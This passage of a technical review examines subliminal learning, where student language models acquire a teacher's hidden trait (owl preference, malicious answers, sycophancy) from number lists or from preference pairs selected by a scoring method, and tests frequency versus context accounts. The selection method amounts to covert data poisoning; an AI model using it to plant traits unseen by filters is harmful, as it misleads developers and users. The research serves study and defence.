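Suppose the owl vector adds 0.1 to the logit of "7" after every prefix. This raises the odds of "7" over any other digit by about 10.5%. If the teacher samples at random, the lists contain more 7s, and a student could learn the shift from the counts alone. If the teacher decodes greedily, "7" replaces another digit only at near-ties. The only evidence of the vector is then at divergence tokens, although these also raise the number of 7s.

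In a real model, the later layers process the vector together with the rest of the text, so its effect on a digit can depend on the context. It might make "7" more likely after one prefix and less likely after another. How often each digit appears overall could then stay the same, and only the teacher's choices in context would reveal the vector. If the vector acted only at the output layer, it would favour the same numbers everywhere, as in token entanglement.

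The account also fits the finding that masking divergence tokens can weaken transfer without ending it. In sampled data, the labels at other positions still push the student towards the vector on average.

Liu and colleagues also describe the trait as a direction, but they derive it from how biased and neutral system prompts change the probabilities of whole responses. In their model, a response's preference gap is approximately its inner product with that direction. They can therefore estimate how far each response favours the trait without determining whether its token counts or its choices in context are responsible.

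## Small preferences that add up over training

For each response in the training data, Liu and colleagues compute a preference gap, which measures how much more probable the response is under the biased system prompt than under neutral ones. Let $P_b(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with the biased prompt gives response $y$ to request $x$, and let $P_1,\dots,P_K$ be the same model's probabilities under $K$ neutral prompts. The gap is

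$$G(x,y) = \log P_b(y\mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P_k(y\mid x)$$

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the gap is a sum over tokens too. Here is an invented response of two tokens, with one neutral prompt:

| Token | Probability, biased prompt | Probability, neutral prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | 0.35 | 0.30 | +0.154 |
| "4", after "7" | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.105 |
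| Whole response | 0.1575 | 0.15 | +0.049 |

The bias makes "7" more probable and "4" less probable, and it makes the whole response 5% more probable. Liu and colleagues divide the gap by the number of tokens to compare responses of different lengths.

The "neutral" prompts in the owl experiments tell the model to love cats, dogs, tigers or whales, so the gap measures only what separates owls from other animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, lists from an owl-loving teacher had an average gap of only 0.006 per token, and more than a quarter of them had a negative gap. In Blank and colleagues' test, the effect of a cat prompt compared with no cat prompt was 0.141 per token. The two experiments used different data, but the contrast suggests that most of an animal prompt's effect on number lists is the same for every animal.

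### Why the average gap is positive, and when it might not be

If the teacher samples its responses at random from $P_b$, the average gap for a request is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_b}[G] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_y P_b(y)\log\frac{P_b(y)}{P_k(y)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_b\,\|\,P_k)$$

Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative. The logarithm is concave, so the average of $\log(P_k/P_b)$ under $P_b$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $P_k/P_b$. The average of $P_k/P_b$ is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and reversing the sign gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\ge 0$. The average gap is positive whenever the biased prompt gives a different distribution of responses from at least one neutral prompt. Individual responses can still have negative gaps.

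Filtering weakens this guarantee slightly. If a biased teacher's lists pass the filter 90% of the time and a neutral teacher's pass 99% of the time, the filter adds $\log(0.90/0.99)$, or about −0.095, to the gap of every list that remains. With gaps this small, that could make the average gap negative. It would not change the ranking of lists written for the same request.

The proof fails for greedy decoding, because the teacher no longer draws from $P_b$. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the bias only flattens the distribution:

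| Token | Neutral prompt | Biased prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.405 |
| "7" | 0.1 | 0.4 | +1.386 |

A teacher that samples at random has an average gap of $0.6\times(-0.405)+0.4\times1.386$, or +0.311. A greedy teacher writes "4" every time, so its gap is always −0.405, and training on its output moves the student away from the biased distribution.

A weaker statement does hold for greedy data. With one neutral prompt, the biased teacher's choice at a divergence token has a higher gap than the neutral model's choice. This is because the difference between the two gaps is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' odds of the biased teacher's choice over the neutral model's, and the biased teacher's odds are higher. In the two-token example both teachers write "4", so the biased list is the same as a control list. For greedy data, therefore, the sign of the gap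 matters less than the comparison with a control.

### From gaps to drift

To connect the gap to training, Liu and colleagues assume that log probabilities are roughly linear in the system prompt. Each system prompt $s$ has a vector $\psi(s)$, each request and response together have a vector $\phi(x,y)$, and the log probability of the response is approximately their inner product. The trait direction $d$ is the biased prompt's vector minus the average of the neutral prompts' vectors, which gives

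$$G(x,y)\approx\langle d,\phi(x,y)\rangle$$

These vectors come from a table of log probabilities, so $d$ is not a steering vector in the model's activations, though both represent changes caused by the biased prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested the assumption on tables with 10 or 14 system prompts and 300 responses. Three dimensions captured at least 99.3% of the sum of the squared entries, but much of that is because some responses are more probable than others under any prompt. After they subtracted the neutral average for each response, three dimensions captured between 72.5% and 90.3%. This is a modest test, because tables with so few rows have at most 14 dimensions.

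The student's drift is the distance that its vector $\psi$, under its ordinary system prompt, has moved along $d$ since training began. Liu and colleagues split the drift after $T$ updates into a part due to the gaps and a remainder:

$$\text{drift} = \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\gamma_t G_t}_{S_T} + N_T$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $G_t$ is the gap of the response used at update $t$, and $\gamma_t \ge 0$ measures how easily the student can move along $d$ at that update. $N_T$ contains everything else, such as the effects of the optimiser and of parts of the responses unrelated to the trait. The student must drift towards the trait if $S_T > |N_T|$.

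This is close to an accounting identity, because the remainder $N_T$ is whatever the gaps do not explain. Whether the signal exceeds the remainder is an empirical question. If the remainder behaves like random noise, it grows more slowly than the signal, so even a very small average gap eventually dominates. If it pushes steadily against the trait, more training will not make the signal dominate.

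### Does the gap predict what the student learns?

Liu and colleagues estimate drift from the student's answers to a fixed set of questions. To measure its preference for owls, they ask for its favourite animal in ten ways and track the log probability of "Owl" relative to "Cat", "Dog", "Tiger" and "Whale". They also study a malicious teacher, which has a system prompt to guide users towards harmful actions but again writes only number lists. To measure this trait, they use questions with fixed safe and harmful answers.

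They first applied a single update to the untrained student for each response separately and measured how far that update moved the student. They then sorted the responses into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 updates.

| Model and trait | Correlation of gap with drift after one update | Correlation of average gap with drift after 200 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owl | 0.088 | 0.835 |
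| Qwen, malicious | 0.183 | 0.845 |
| Llama, owl | 0.048 | 0.805 |
| Llama, malicious | 0.272 | 0.769 |

The correlations over 200 updates are good evidence that the gap in a set of number lists predicts how training on them changes answers about animals. They are weaker evidence for gradual accumulation, because the one-update figures compare single responses while the 200-update figures compare groups of about 700. Averaging over a group reduces noise, so it would raise the correlation even if nothing built up over time. Measuring the same groups from the first update onwards would separate the effect of averaging from that of accumulation.

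Better evidence of a gradual build-up comes from *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, an informal set of experiments on Qwen. In one run, a student trained on 500,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand updates, and then the rate of "cat" answers rose abruptly. But the probability it gave to "cat" had been climbing smoothly from the start. The jump probably came from the sampling method, which never outputs tokens below a cutoff.

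Liu and colleagues also tested behaviour by ranking number lists by gap, dividing them into six groups of 10,000, and training a student on each group. The lists in the owl test came from a teacher that preferred cats, so any owl preference had to come from the selection.

| Gap of the training lists | Qwen, names an owl | Qwen, malicious answers | Llama, names an owl | Llama, malicious answers |
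|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 15.7% | 36.4% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| Second | 16.3% | 41.4% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Third | 0.8% | 32.7% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Fourth | 0.4% | 13.0% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Fifth | 0.1% | 15.6% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Lowest | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

The owl result in Qwen is striking because untrained Qwen names an owl in only 1.1% of answers, and nothing but the choice of lists favoured owls. For malicious answers, ranking mattered mostly among the lowest-ranked lists. Students trained on 10,000 lists picked at random from the same malicious teacher gave malicious answers 31.3% of the time, only five percentage points less than the highest group. The measured drift also didn't match behaviour here, since the fifth group's student drifted slightly further than the highest group's but gave malicious answers less than half as often. Each entry comes from a single training run,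 so small differences mean little.

Updating the ranking during training had a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues started with the 10,000 owl lists that had the highest gaps and replaced 3,000 of them after each of the first nine passes through the data. When they chose the replacements by their gap under the partly trained student, Qwen students ended up naming owls in 96.1% of answers, compared with 1.7% with random replacements and 9.2% with no replacements. A list that favours owls for the untrained model may stop doing so later in training. The result suggests that continuing to supply lists with high current gaps keeps the drift going.

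In Llama, only the highest owl group clearly stands out, and the malicious results show no order. These weak results may not be due to the lists themselves. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that makes a set of number lists most probable. By the divergence argument above, the best possible prompt for unfiltered random samples is the teacher's own. Their search recovered prompts that named the teacher's animal even from Llama lists that had barely changed the students trained on them, so the information was in the data even though training did not turn it into behaviour.

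The gap also poorly predicts how much of the preference transfers across different kinds of text. Liu and colleagues had an owl-loving Qwen teacher produce several kinds of text and kept the 10,000 examples of each with the highest gaps. The average gap per token was 0.144 for made-up Python expressions and 0.002 for solutions to maths problems. Students trained on the Python data named owls in 0.7% of answers, less often than the untrained model, while students trained on the maths data did so in 18.7%. In the accounting above, the difference must come from $\gamma_t$ or $N_T$, and no one can yet predict either from the text.

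### Holding the drift down

If drift causes the behaviour, preventing drift should prevent the behaviour. Liu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that is zero while the measured drift stays within a narrow band around its starting value and rises with the square of any excess. With this penalty, the share of malicious answers from Qwen students fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, averaged over three runs, and the students' accuracy on the number lists did not change. A more general penalty, which kept the student's whole output distribution near the original model's, suppressed malicious answers as much only when it lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

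The constraint is a useful defence against a known trait, but it is partly circular as evidence about the mechanism. For owls, it penalises the student for raising the probability of "Owl" on ten questions about favourite animals, and the student is then tested on questions about favourite animals. The penalty would work against any process that made "Owl" more probable, because the increase would count as drift.

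The control experiments support the same conclusion. Constraining a random direction at right angles to the owl direction barely helped, reducing owl answers from 15.4% to 13.0%. Constraining a direction built from the same questions with shuffled animal labels reduced them to 2.6%, close to the 2.0% for the correct direction, even though nearly a quarter of the usual owl drift remained. Stopping the preference therefore doesn't require holding the owl direction still, perhaps because limiting changes in other differences among the animal answers is enough.

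### Five tokens with most of the gap

The gap of a response is the sum of its tokens' gaps, which vary greatly in size. Liu and colleagues measured the absolute gap of every token in about 7,300 number lists per trait. On average, the five largest made up 67% of a list's total absolute gap for owls and 71% for malicious responses.

Lists in these experiments are typically around 40 tokens long, so five tokens are about an eighth of the text. Picking the five largest gaps after the fact always gives them more than an equal share of the total. If the sizes of 40 gaps followed an exponential distribution, the top five would hold about 38%. Separators make the shares more uneven, since the format usually fixes them and their gaps should be close to zero. The measured shares are still well above 38%.

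Liu and colleagues take this to explain why divergence tokens are sparse. It shows that the biased prompt affects a few choices much more than the rest, but those choices may not be divergence tokens, because a token with a large gap can remain the top choice and a tiny gap can reverse a near-tie. Absolute values also remove the sign, so some of the five may count against the trait.

Liu and colleagues did not train students with those five tokens masked from the loss. Comparing such students with ones trained with the same number of divergence tokens masked would show which definition better identifies the tokens that matter.

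### Selecting a trait from existing data

The cat-loving teacher's lists that produced owl-loving students suggest that the teacher need not have the trait at all. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, go further and do without a teacher's text. They start from an ordinary preference dataset, in which each prompt $x$ comes with a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. A model then scores every pair by how much a system prompt $s$ strengthens its preference for the chosen response:

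$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(y^+\mid s,x)}{P(y^-\mid s,x)} - \log\frac{P(y^+\mid x)}{P(y^-\mid x)}$$

Suppose the chosen response is $e^{1.7}$ times as probable as the rejected one with no system prompt, and $e^{2.0}$ times as probable when a system prompt tells the model to love owls. The pair's score is $2.0 - 1.7 = 0.3$, which equals the preference gap of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, with an empty prompt as the only neutral prompt. The method, which Aden-Ali and colleagues call Logit-Linear Selection, keeps the highest-scoring pairs. According to Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), it also adjusts the scores for length and discards pairs with negative scores. The student trains on the selected pairs without the system prompt, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

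The method is based on the same linear approximation that Liu and colleagues use. Syla and Li (2026) apply it to ordinary fine-tuning in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. They show that if training changes the student's vector $\psi$ but hardly affects the response vectors $\phi$, the training objective is approximately the inner product of $\psi$ with the sum of all the response vectors. Training therefore moves $\psi$ roughly towards that sum, even if no single response vector points clearly towards the trait.

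An invented example shows how vectors that each align only slightly with a trait direction can have a sum that aligns with it strongly. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) puts the number of dimensions that capture most of the structure in real models at about 10,000. Two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. Suppose 25,000 vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.01 along the trait direction and are otherwise random. Their sum has a component of 250 along the trait direction and only about 158 in all other directions combined, so its cosine with the trait direction is about 0.85.

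Real responses are not random in this way. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that the vectors for responses in ordinary fine-tuning data tend to point in similar directions, which can drown out the trait. They expect selection to work better on preference data, because subtracting the rejected response's vector from the chosen one's gives more varied directions.

Shetty states a theorem for this case. Under the linear approximation and some further assumptions, when a student nearly minimises the DPO loss on the selected pairs, the shift in its preferences between responses correlates with the shift the system prompt would have caused. The theorem assumes, without proof, that the response vectors of real models stay fixed during training.

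Aden-Ali and colleagues used OLMo2-7B-Instruct to score the Tulu 2.5 preference dataset, which developers use to train helpful assistants. They kept the top-scoring tenth and removed examples directly related to the trait. Students trained on the remaining examples brought up the target animal in answers to everyday questions. One mentioned "the elephant in the bushes" while explaining how to budget. Students trained on other selections replied in a foreign language, even though their training data was all in English, or adopted the persona of an evil ruler. The effects also appeared in students from different model families than the scoring model.

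Hu and colleagues reproduced the cross-model result with two new selections, one for misalignment and one for sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). They used OLMo-2-1B to score 740,000 pairs, with each response cut to 20 tokens, and kept 25,000. Compared with training on random pairs, training on the selected pairs strengthened the intended trait in OLMo-2-1B and four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* also reports that the method passed on a preference for owls within OLMo-2-1B.

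Syla and Li attribute the cross-model effect to response vectors that are approximately the same in different models. This similarity would be less surprising for prose than for numbers, because models trained on similar text should associate the same sentences with eagerness to please. Some of the selected pairs may also show the trait faintly. If the chosen response begins by agreeing and the rejected one begins with a correction, the pair weakly but openly demonstrates sycophancy, and a filter for explicit mentions could miss it. It is harder to explain in this way why a model trained only on English would reply in Spanish.

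Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer through number lists between Qwen, Llama and Gemma, even when the student ranked another model's lists and trained on the quarter with the highest gaps. In most of the owl comparisons, those lists started with a higher average gap than lists from the student's own model. Students learned to predict the numbers almost perfectly but did not keep moving towards the trait, so a high initial gap was not enough for the signal to accumulate.

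## Whether token frequencies are enough without order and context

A list's preference gap adds up every change the bias made to the list, so it cannot show whether the student learns from how often numbers appear or where they appear. Two invented datasets illustrate how shuffling the numbers can separate these possibilities. Both contain only the digits "4" and "7", and half of the digits follow an even number while half follow an odd one.

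| Teacher | "7" after an even number | "7" after an odd number | "7" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Biased, swaps "4" and "7" by context | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Biased, writes more 7s everywhere | 50% | 70% | 60% |

Suppose we randomly shuffle all the digits across a dataset's lists. The context-swapping teacher's lists then have a "7" 50% of the time after any number, the same as the unbiased teacher's shuffled lists, so a student can't learn anything about the bias from them. The other biased teacher's shuffled lists still have a "7" 60% of the time.

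A real bias may change both frequencies and choices in context. Let $p(y\mid s)$ be the biased teacher's probability of token $y$ after prefix $s$, $q(y\mid s)$ the unbiased teacher's, and $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ their overall frequencies. If both teachers continue the same prefixes, the chain rule for the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s))\big] = D(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\bar p}\big[D(p(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y))\big]$$

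The left side is the average evidence in each token about which teacher wrote it. The first term on the right is the evidence in the token frequencies, which survives shuffling. The second term is the evidence in how tokens are paired with prefixes, which shuffling destroys. For the context-swapping teacher, the total is 0.081, all of it in the second term. For the teacher that writes more 7s, the total is 0.0210, of which 0.0201 is in the first term. These figures measure the evidence available to a student, and training may not turn both kinds into a preference equally well.

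The two accounts make different predictions for four tests:

| Test | If frequencies carry the trait | If choices in context carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the numbers across all lists | Transfer survives | Transfer mostly disappears |
| Draw new numbers independently at the teacher's frequencies | Transfer survives | Transfer mostly disappears |
| Remove the most entangled tokens | Transfer falls, by more if few tokens carry the signal | Transfer survives |
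| Mask the divergence tokens | Transfer falls only as far as masking evens out the frequencies | Transfer mostly disappears |

Masking is the least effective way to tell the accounts apart because it also changes the label frequencies, as Tang and Yen's counts of the word "the" showed.

### Shuffled numbers and missing tokens

Cloud and colleagues ran the shuffling test on GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues ran it on Qwen and Gemma. According to Tang and colleagues, both groups shuffled a teacher's numbers across all of its responses, which kept the full set of numbers but broke their order and their pairing with prompts. Transfer fell sharply in all three models, and both groups concluded that the signal lay in the structure of the sequences rather than in particular numbers.

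Shuffling the numbers reduced transfer in Qwen even though it preserved more than token frequencies. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so moving whole numbers around leaves the order of the digits inside each number intact. If a cat-loving teacher often writes "7" after "0" and "8" within a number, the shuffled lists still contain that pattern. Transfer must therefore have depended mostly on choices that vary with the prompt or with earlier numbers in the list.

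However, transfer can fall by a larger proportion than the signal does. Suppose the original lists raise the log-odds of "owl" by 4, which takes it from 1% of answers to 36%. If token frequencies alone had half that effect on the log-odds, they would raise it to only 7%. The increase in "owl" answers would be just 17% of the original increase, even though the frequencies carried half of the signal.

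Shuffling may also change what the student learns in ways unrelated to the lost information. A language model predicts each number in a list partly from the numbers before it, and training on shuffled lists weakens that reliance. The resulting updates could mask a small shift in frequencies that the student would have learned from unshuffled lists. A control student trained on shuffled unbiased lists would show whether those updates change its answers about animals, but not whether they mask such a shift.

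Shuffling completions between prompts avoids part of this problem, because it preserves the order within each completion as well as the overall frequencies. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, fine-tuned a teacher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and trained students on completions that contained only numbers. The students' scores on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems, rose as the number of completions grew. The scores stayed much flatter when the experimenters paired the completions with the wrong prompts. For this trait, much of the signal apparently lay in which numbers the teacher wrote for which prompt. A mathematical skill may depend on context more than a liking for owls does, so the result may not extend to animal preferences.

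Removing the entangled tokens tests the narrower claim that the trait needs particular numbers, such as 087. Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference passes on without these tokens, and Blank and colleagues report the same. This is evidence against the version of token entanglement in which a few strongly linked numbers cause most of the transfer.

The removal result is much weaker evidence against the frequency-based account as a whole. If the numbers are equally common, their output vectors are random, and each number's frequency shifts in proportion to its overlap with "owl", then each number pushes the student towards "owl" in proportion to the square of its overlap. Under these assumptions, the 5% of numbers with the highest overlap supply about 22% of the total push, so removing them leaves about 78%. Numbers with slightly negative overlap also contribute, by becoming rarer.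 A frequency signal spread over hundreds of numbers would therefore remain after the removal, as would a signal at divergence tokens.

### Numbers drawn at the teacher's frequencies

Tang and colleagues built number lists that kept only how often a teacher produced each number, and in small models much of the teacher's preference survived. They made the teachers by fine-tuning copies of Pythia-160M on 50 phrases such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the target animal. The teachers then continued lists of numbers at temperature 1. The researchers took the first number from each of 10,000 completions and counted how often each number appeared.

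The synthetic lists were completions by the untuned model with every number replaced by a random draw from the biased teacher's counts. The prompts, separators and list lengths stayed the same. Each new number was therefore unrelated to the prompt and to the other new numbers. Control students trained on the untuned model's original completions.

The share of transfer that survived is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{p_{\text{redrawn}} - p_{\text{control}}}{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{control}}}$$

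where each $p$ is the student's average probability of completing a preference sentence with the target animal. For dogs, this probability was 0.730 after training on the teacher's real lists, 0.459 after the redrawn lists and 0.011 in the control, which gives a retention of 62%. On a log-odds scale the same averages give 79%. The test covered four animals and three versions of the model:

| Animal | Original Pythia-160M | Same initial weights, different data order | Different initial weights and data order |
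|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 62% | 92% | 46% |
| Cat | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| Lion | 52% | 40% | 72% |
| Pig | 69% | 91% | 47% |

Each figure is an average over five teachers with three students each. The 95% intervals are wide, running from 42% to 82% for dogs in the original model, but they all exclude zero, so token frequencies alone can pass on a preference.

The particular numbers matter too. Across eleven Pythia models, the dog preference transferred more strongly when the teacher concentrated its first numbers on fewer values, with a rank correlation of −0.77 between entropy and transfer. Tang and colleagues tested whether any equally narrow set of numbers would have this effect by permuting the teacher's frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits, which kept the distribution's shape but changed which numbers it favoured. Transfer fell in all six comparisons, and nearly to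 the control level in five. Similarly, Madl found that random tokens of matched frequency transferred nothing to the Pythia students trained with the favoured word left out of the loss.

### One number or ten

The synthetic lists were much longer than the teachers' own. During fine-tuning, each teacher had learned to write an animal and then an end-of-text token, and this carried over to numbers. The untuned model ended the text in only 3.9% of its completions and wrote 12.8 numbers on average. The five dog teachers in the retention test wrote between 1.0 and 1.2 numbers per completion at the later checkpoints.

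A completion of one number has no internal order, so redrawing it can only break its link to the prompt. The Pythia test therefore destroyed far less structure than shuffling lists of ten numbers does. The redrawn lists also gave the student about ten samples of the teacher's frequencies per prompt, while the real completions gave one. The extra length cannot explain the transfer, because the control lists were just as long, but it could inflate the retention figures.

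To match the lengths, the experimenters cut each synthetic completion to a single redrawn number. They also tested twelve teachers whose completions averaged between 1.5 and 5 numbers. Both tests used checkpoints, copies of the model that its developers saved during pretraining. The figures below are for the dog preference, with teacher and student from the same checkpoint.

| Training lists | 115,000 steps | 125,000 steps | 143,000 steps (final) |
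|---|---|---|---|
| About ten redrawn numbers | 111% | 101% | 62% |
| One redrawn number | 61% | 63% | 29% |
| About ten redrawn numbers, teachers with longer completions | 47% | 54% | 11% |

For the final model, matching the length cuts retention from 62% to 29%. For teachers that wrote longer completions, retention is only 11%, even though the redrawn lists still had the advantage of extra numbers. This result is much closer to the sharp falls in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. Within each of these checkpoints, retention was lower for teachers with longer completions, with rank correlations between −0.81 and −0.92.

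In a comparison with one student per teacher, drawing the synthetic lists from the teacher's numbers at all positions, instead of only its first numbers, lowered retention from 41% to 32% at 115,000 steps and from 46% to 22% at 125,000. Missing information from later numbers therefore does not seem to explain why the first-number lists did badly for these teachers.

Adding numbers from an unbiased model also weakens the signal. In all six comparisons, a single redrawn number transferred less when the untuned model's own numbers followed it than it did alone. This makes sense if the student learns one general shift in its number frequencies, because every unbiased label pulls that shift back towards zero. A long list in which the bias affects only a few numbers may therefore pass on less through frequencies than a short one.

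### The teacher's checkpoint

Length does not explain why retention differs between checkpoints. All 22 teachers in the length comparison retained more at 125,000 steps than at the end of pretraining, even though they wrote longer completions at 125,000 steps. With a single redrawn number, retention was 4% at 75,000 steps and between 14% and 24% from 85,000 to 105,000 steps, then rose above 60% and fell again.

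To see whether the teacher or the student causes this variation, Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from the same eight checkpoints in every combination, training each student on its teacher's numbers. Averaged over students, retention ranged from 28% to 129% across teachers. Averaged over teachers, it stayed between 76% and 92% for all students from 95,000 steps onwards. Students that learned well from real lists also learned well from redrawn ones, with a rank correlation of 0.976 between their fitted responsiveness to the two kinds of list.

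The difference is clearest in the last two teachers in the grid, which had the same model size, tokenizer, target animal and biasing method. Real lists from the final checkpoint passed on the dog preference about as strongly as those from the checkpoint at 125,000 steps, but its redrawn lists passed on less than those from the earlier one. Part of the signal seems to have moved from the overall frequencies into the teacher's response to particular prompts during the last 18,000 steps.

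In the larger OLMo-1B base models, token frequencies carried less of the trait. For the elephant preference, redrawn lists kept 5%, 36% and 28% of transfer in three models trained on the same corpus with different random seeds, and 27% in a fourth trained on another corpus. The model that kept 5% had the strongest transfer from real lists. In the two cases tested, training students for longer did not raise transfer from redrawn lists to the level from real lists. Transfer from redrawn lists peaked after three to five passes through the data and then fell towards the control, while transfer from real lists levelled off.

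### Random numbers with no teacher

A student can also acquire a preference from numbers that no model wrote. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) paired 19,990 prompts of the usual kind with replies made of uniform random numbers between 0 and 999. They changed models' favourite animals only by choosing which of those numbers to leave out of the loss.

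Long and Paulo chose which numbers to mask by scoring each number in each reply. They first trained a student on all the random numbers. They then computed the gradient that would make this student more likely to name the target animal as its favourite, and subtracted the average gradient for 16 other animals. A number's score is the dot product of this difference with the number's own training gradient, which estimates how far training on that number moves the student towards the target. They then trained a fresh LoRA student on the same lists, masking the numbers with the lowest scores.

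In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, masking the 27% of numbers that counted most against elephants raised the share of "elephant" answers from 17% to 80%. The same method raised the share for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%. Snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only between 6% and 8%, and the share for polar bears barely changed. Masking the numbers that counted most towards an animal reduced its share to about zero. Masking numbers at random left the elephant share between 18% and 21%. Each result is an average over five seeds.

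The effect came from many tokens, not just a few exceptional ones. Long and Paulo ranked all the numbers from most to least favourable to elephants, split the ranking into tenths, and masked one tenth at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% when they masked the most favourable tenth to 50% when they masked the least favourable, passing the random level near the middle. Scores from the untrained model worked much less well, raising the rate to at most about 28%. A number's influence on the student's answers therefore seems to depend on how far training has gone. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that the correlation between a list's preference gap and the immediate effect of training on it rose and fell during training.

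The mask can add context even though uniform random numbers have no order or context to learn from, so this is weaker support for the frequency-based account than it looks. Suppose the loss skips number $k$ after prefix $s$ with probability $m_k(s)$. On average, the student then trains on labels with probabilities proportional to $1-m_k(s)$. If the mask always skips the same 270 of the 1,000 numbers, it changes only the frequencies, raising each remaining number's effective frequency from 0.1% to 0.137% whatever the prefix. If the mask skips every number 27% of the time, but after different prefixes for different numbers, the overall frequencies stay uniform and all of the signal is in the context.

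Each occurrence of a token has its own score, so the mask could have worked by changing token frequencies, by changing order and context, or both. The method works best in models that store multi-digit numbers as single tokens, where the mask can change the frequencies of up to a thousand tokens. That suggests frequencies play a large part. One could test this by averaging the scores for each number and then masking that number either everywhere or nowhere.

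Even if the result depended only on token frequencies, it would not show that teachers pass on preferences through them. Long and Paulo selected numbers using the answers they wanted to change, whereas a teacher's bias affects its numbers regardless of how those numbers affect a student. The useful numbers also differ between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different seeds or data orders. The experiment does show that an instruction-tuned model can acquire a strong preference without any of a teacher's sequence structure.

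### How changed choices alter frequencies

The two accounts overlap because a bias that works through choices in context usually changes the totals as well. Suppose a greedy teacher makes 100,000 choices, and its bias changes 1,100 of them from "4" to "7" and 900 from "7" to "4". The number of 7s then rises by

$$\Delta N_7 = N_{4\to 7} - N_{7\to 4} = 1{,}100 - 900 = 200$$

The original data contain 2,000 changed labels, each after a particular prefix, but shuffling preserves only the 200 extra 7s. A little transfer after shuffling would therefore be consistent with the position-based account.

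If the same bias favours "7" everywhere, all 2,000 changes might go from "4" to "7". The number of 7s would then rise by 2,000, and shuffling would preserve that increase. But each change is also a divergence token, so masking these tokens would remove the increase from the labels. The masking test would then support the position-based account and the shuffling test the frequency-based one, although both results would come from the same changed labels.

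The cases differ in how lopsided the changes are. The net change is 10% of all changes in the first case and 100% in the second. If a teacher samples at random, its probabilities shift instead of its choices, but the shifts can cancel or add up across contexts in the same way. This could be why retention varies in Pythia, if the teachers at 125,000 steps favour the same numbers after almost every prompt and the final teachers favour different numbers after different prompts.

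### What could explain the conflict

The design of the tests makes the disagreement harder to explain. Tang and colleagues point out that shuffling keeps all of a teacher's numbers, while their synthetic lists keep only the frequencies of its first numbers. The synthetic lists should have passed on less, yet in Pythia they passed on more.

Token frequencies carried the most in the 160-million-parameter models, less in OLMo-1B, and apparently the least in Qwen and the other large models, so model size may matter. But retention varied from 5% to 36% between OLMo models of the same size trained on the same corpus, and by even more between checkpoints of a single Pythia model. Something other than size must cause most of that variation.

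Instruction tuning cannot be the whole explanation either, because the OLMo models had no instruction tuning and token frequencies still carried little of the preference in them. An instruction-tuned model might tie its numbers more closely to the prompt, because it treats the prompt as a request to continue a particular sequence. No one has yet compared retention in the same model before and after instruction tuning.

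The evidence for tokenization as an explanation is also mixed. Masking random numbers worked best with single-token numbers, and Velmurugan could not recover the link between animals and numbers in two Qwen models by scoring every digit. In a model that splits numbers into digits, even the frequency of 087 depends partly on context, through how often "7" follows "0" and "8". However, Pythia and OLMo gave different results despite having similar tokenizers. Shuffling also sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, whose tokenizer keeps numbers of up to three digits whole.

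The way the experimenters biased the teacher is a more promising explanation. Cloud and colleagues' main experiment used a system prompt, while Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their teachers, often until they gave the target animal a probability above 0.99. Changing the weights that strongly might make a teacher favour the same numbers after every prompt. Kim and Choi's results are evidence against this explanation, however, because the teachers whose numbers clearly shifted were the ones with system prompts. Fine-tuning does not always visibly shift the frequencies, and the strength of the bias may matter more than how the teacher acquired it.

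Fine-tuning also shortened the lists in Pythia, and here the evidence is more direct. Teachers that wrote longer completions retained only 11% in the final model, so part of the apparent conflict with the shuffling experiments probably comes from comparing completions of one number with lists of several. In OLMo, short completions were not enough for high retention. Its strongest teachers also wrote mostly one number, so the prompt was the only context the redrawing could destroy. Their choice of number presumably depended more on the prompt than the choice of the Pythia teachers at 115,000 and 125,000 steps did. The second term of the chain rule measures this dependence, and researchers could estimate it from the teachers' probabilities without training a student.

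## Whether teacher and student must share the same weights

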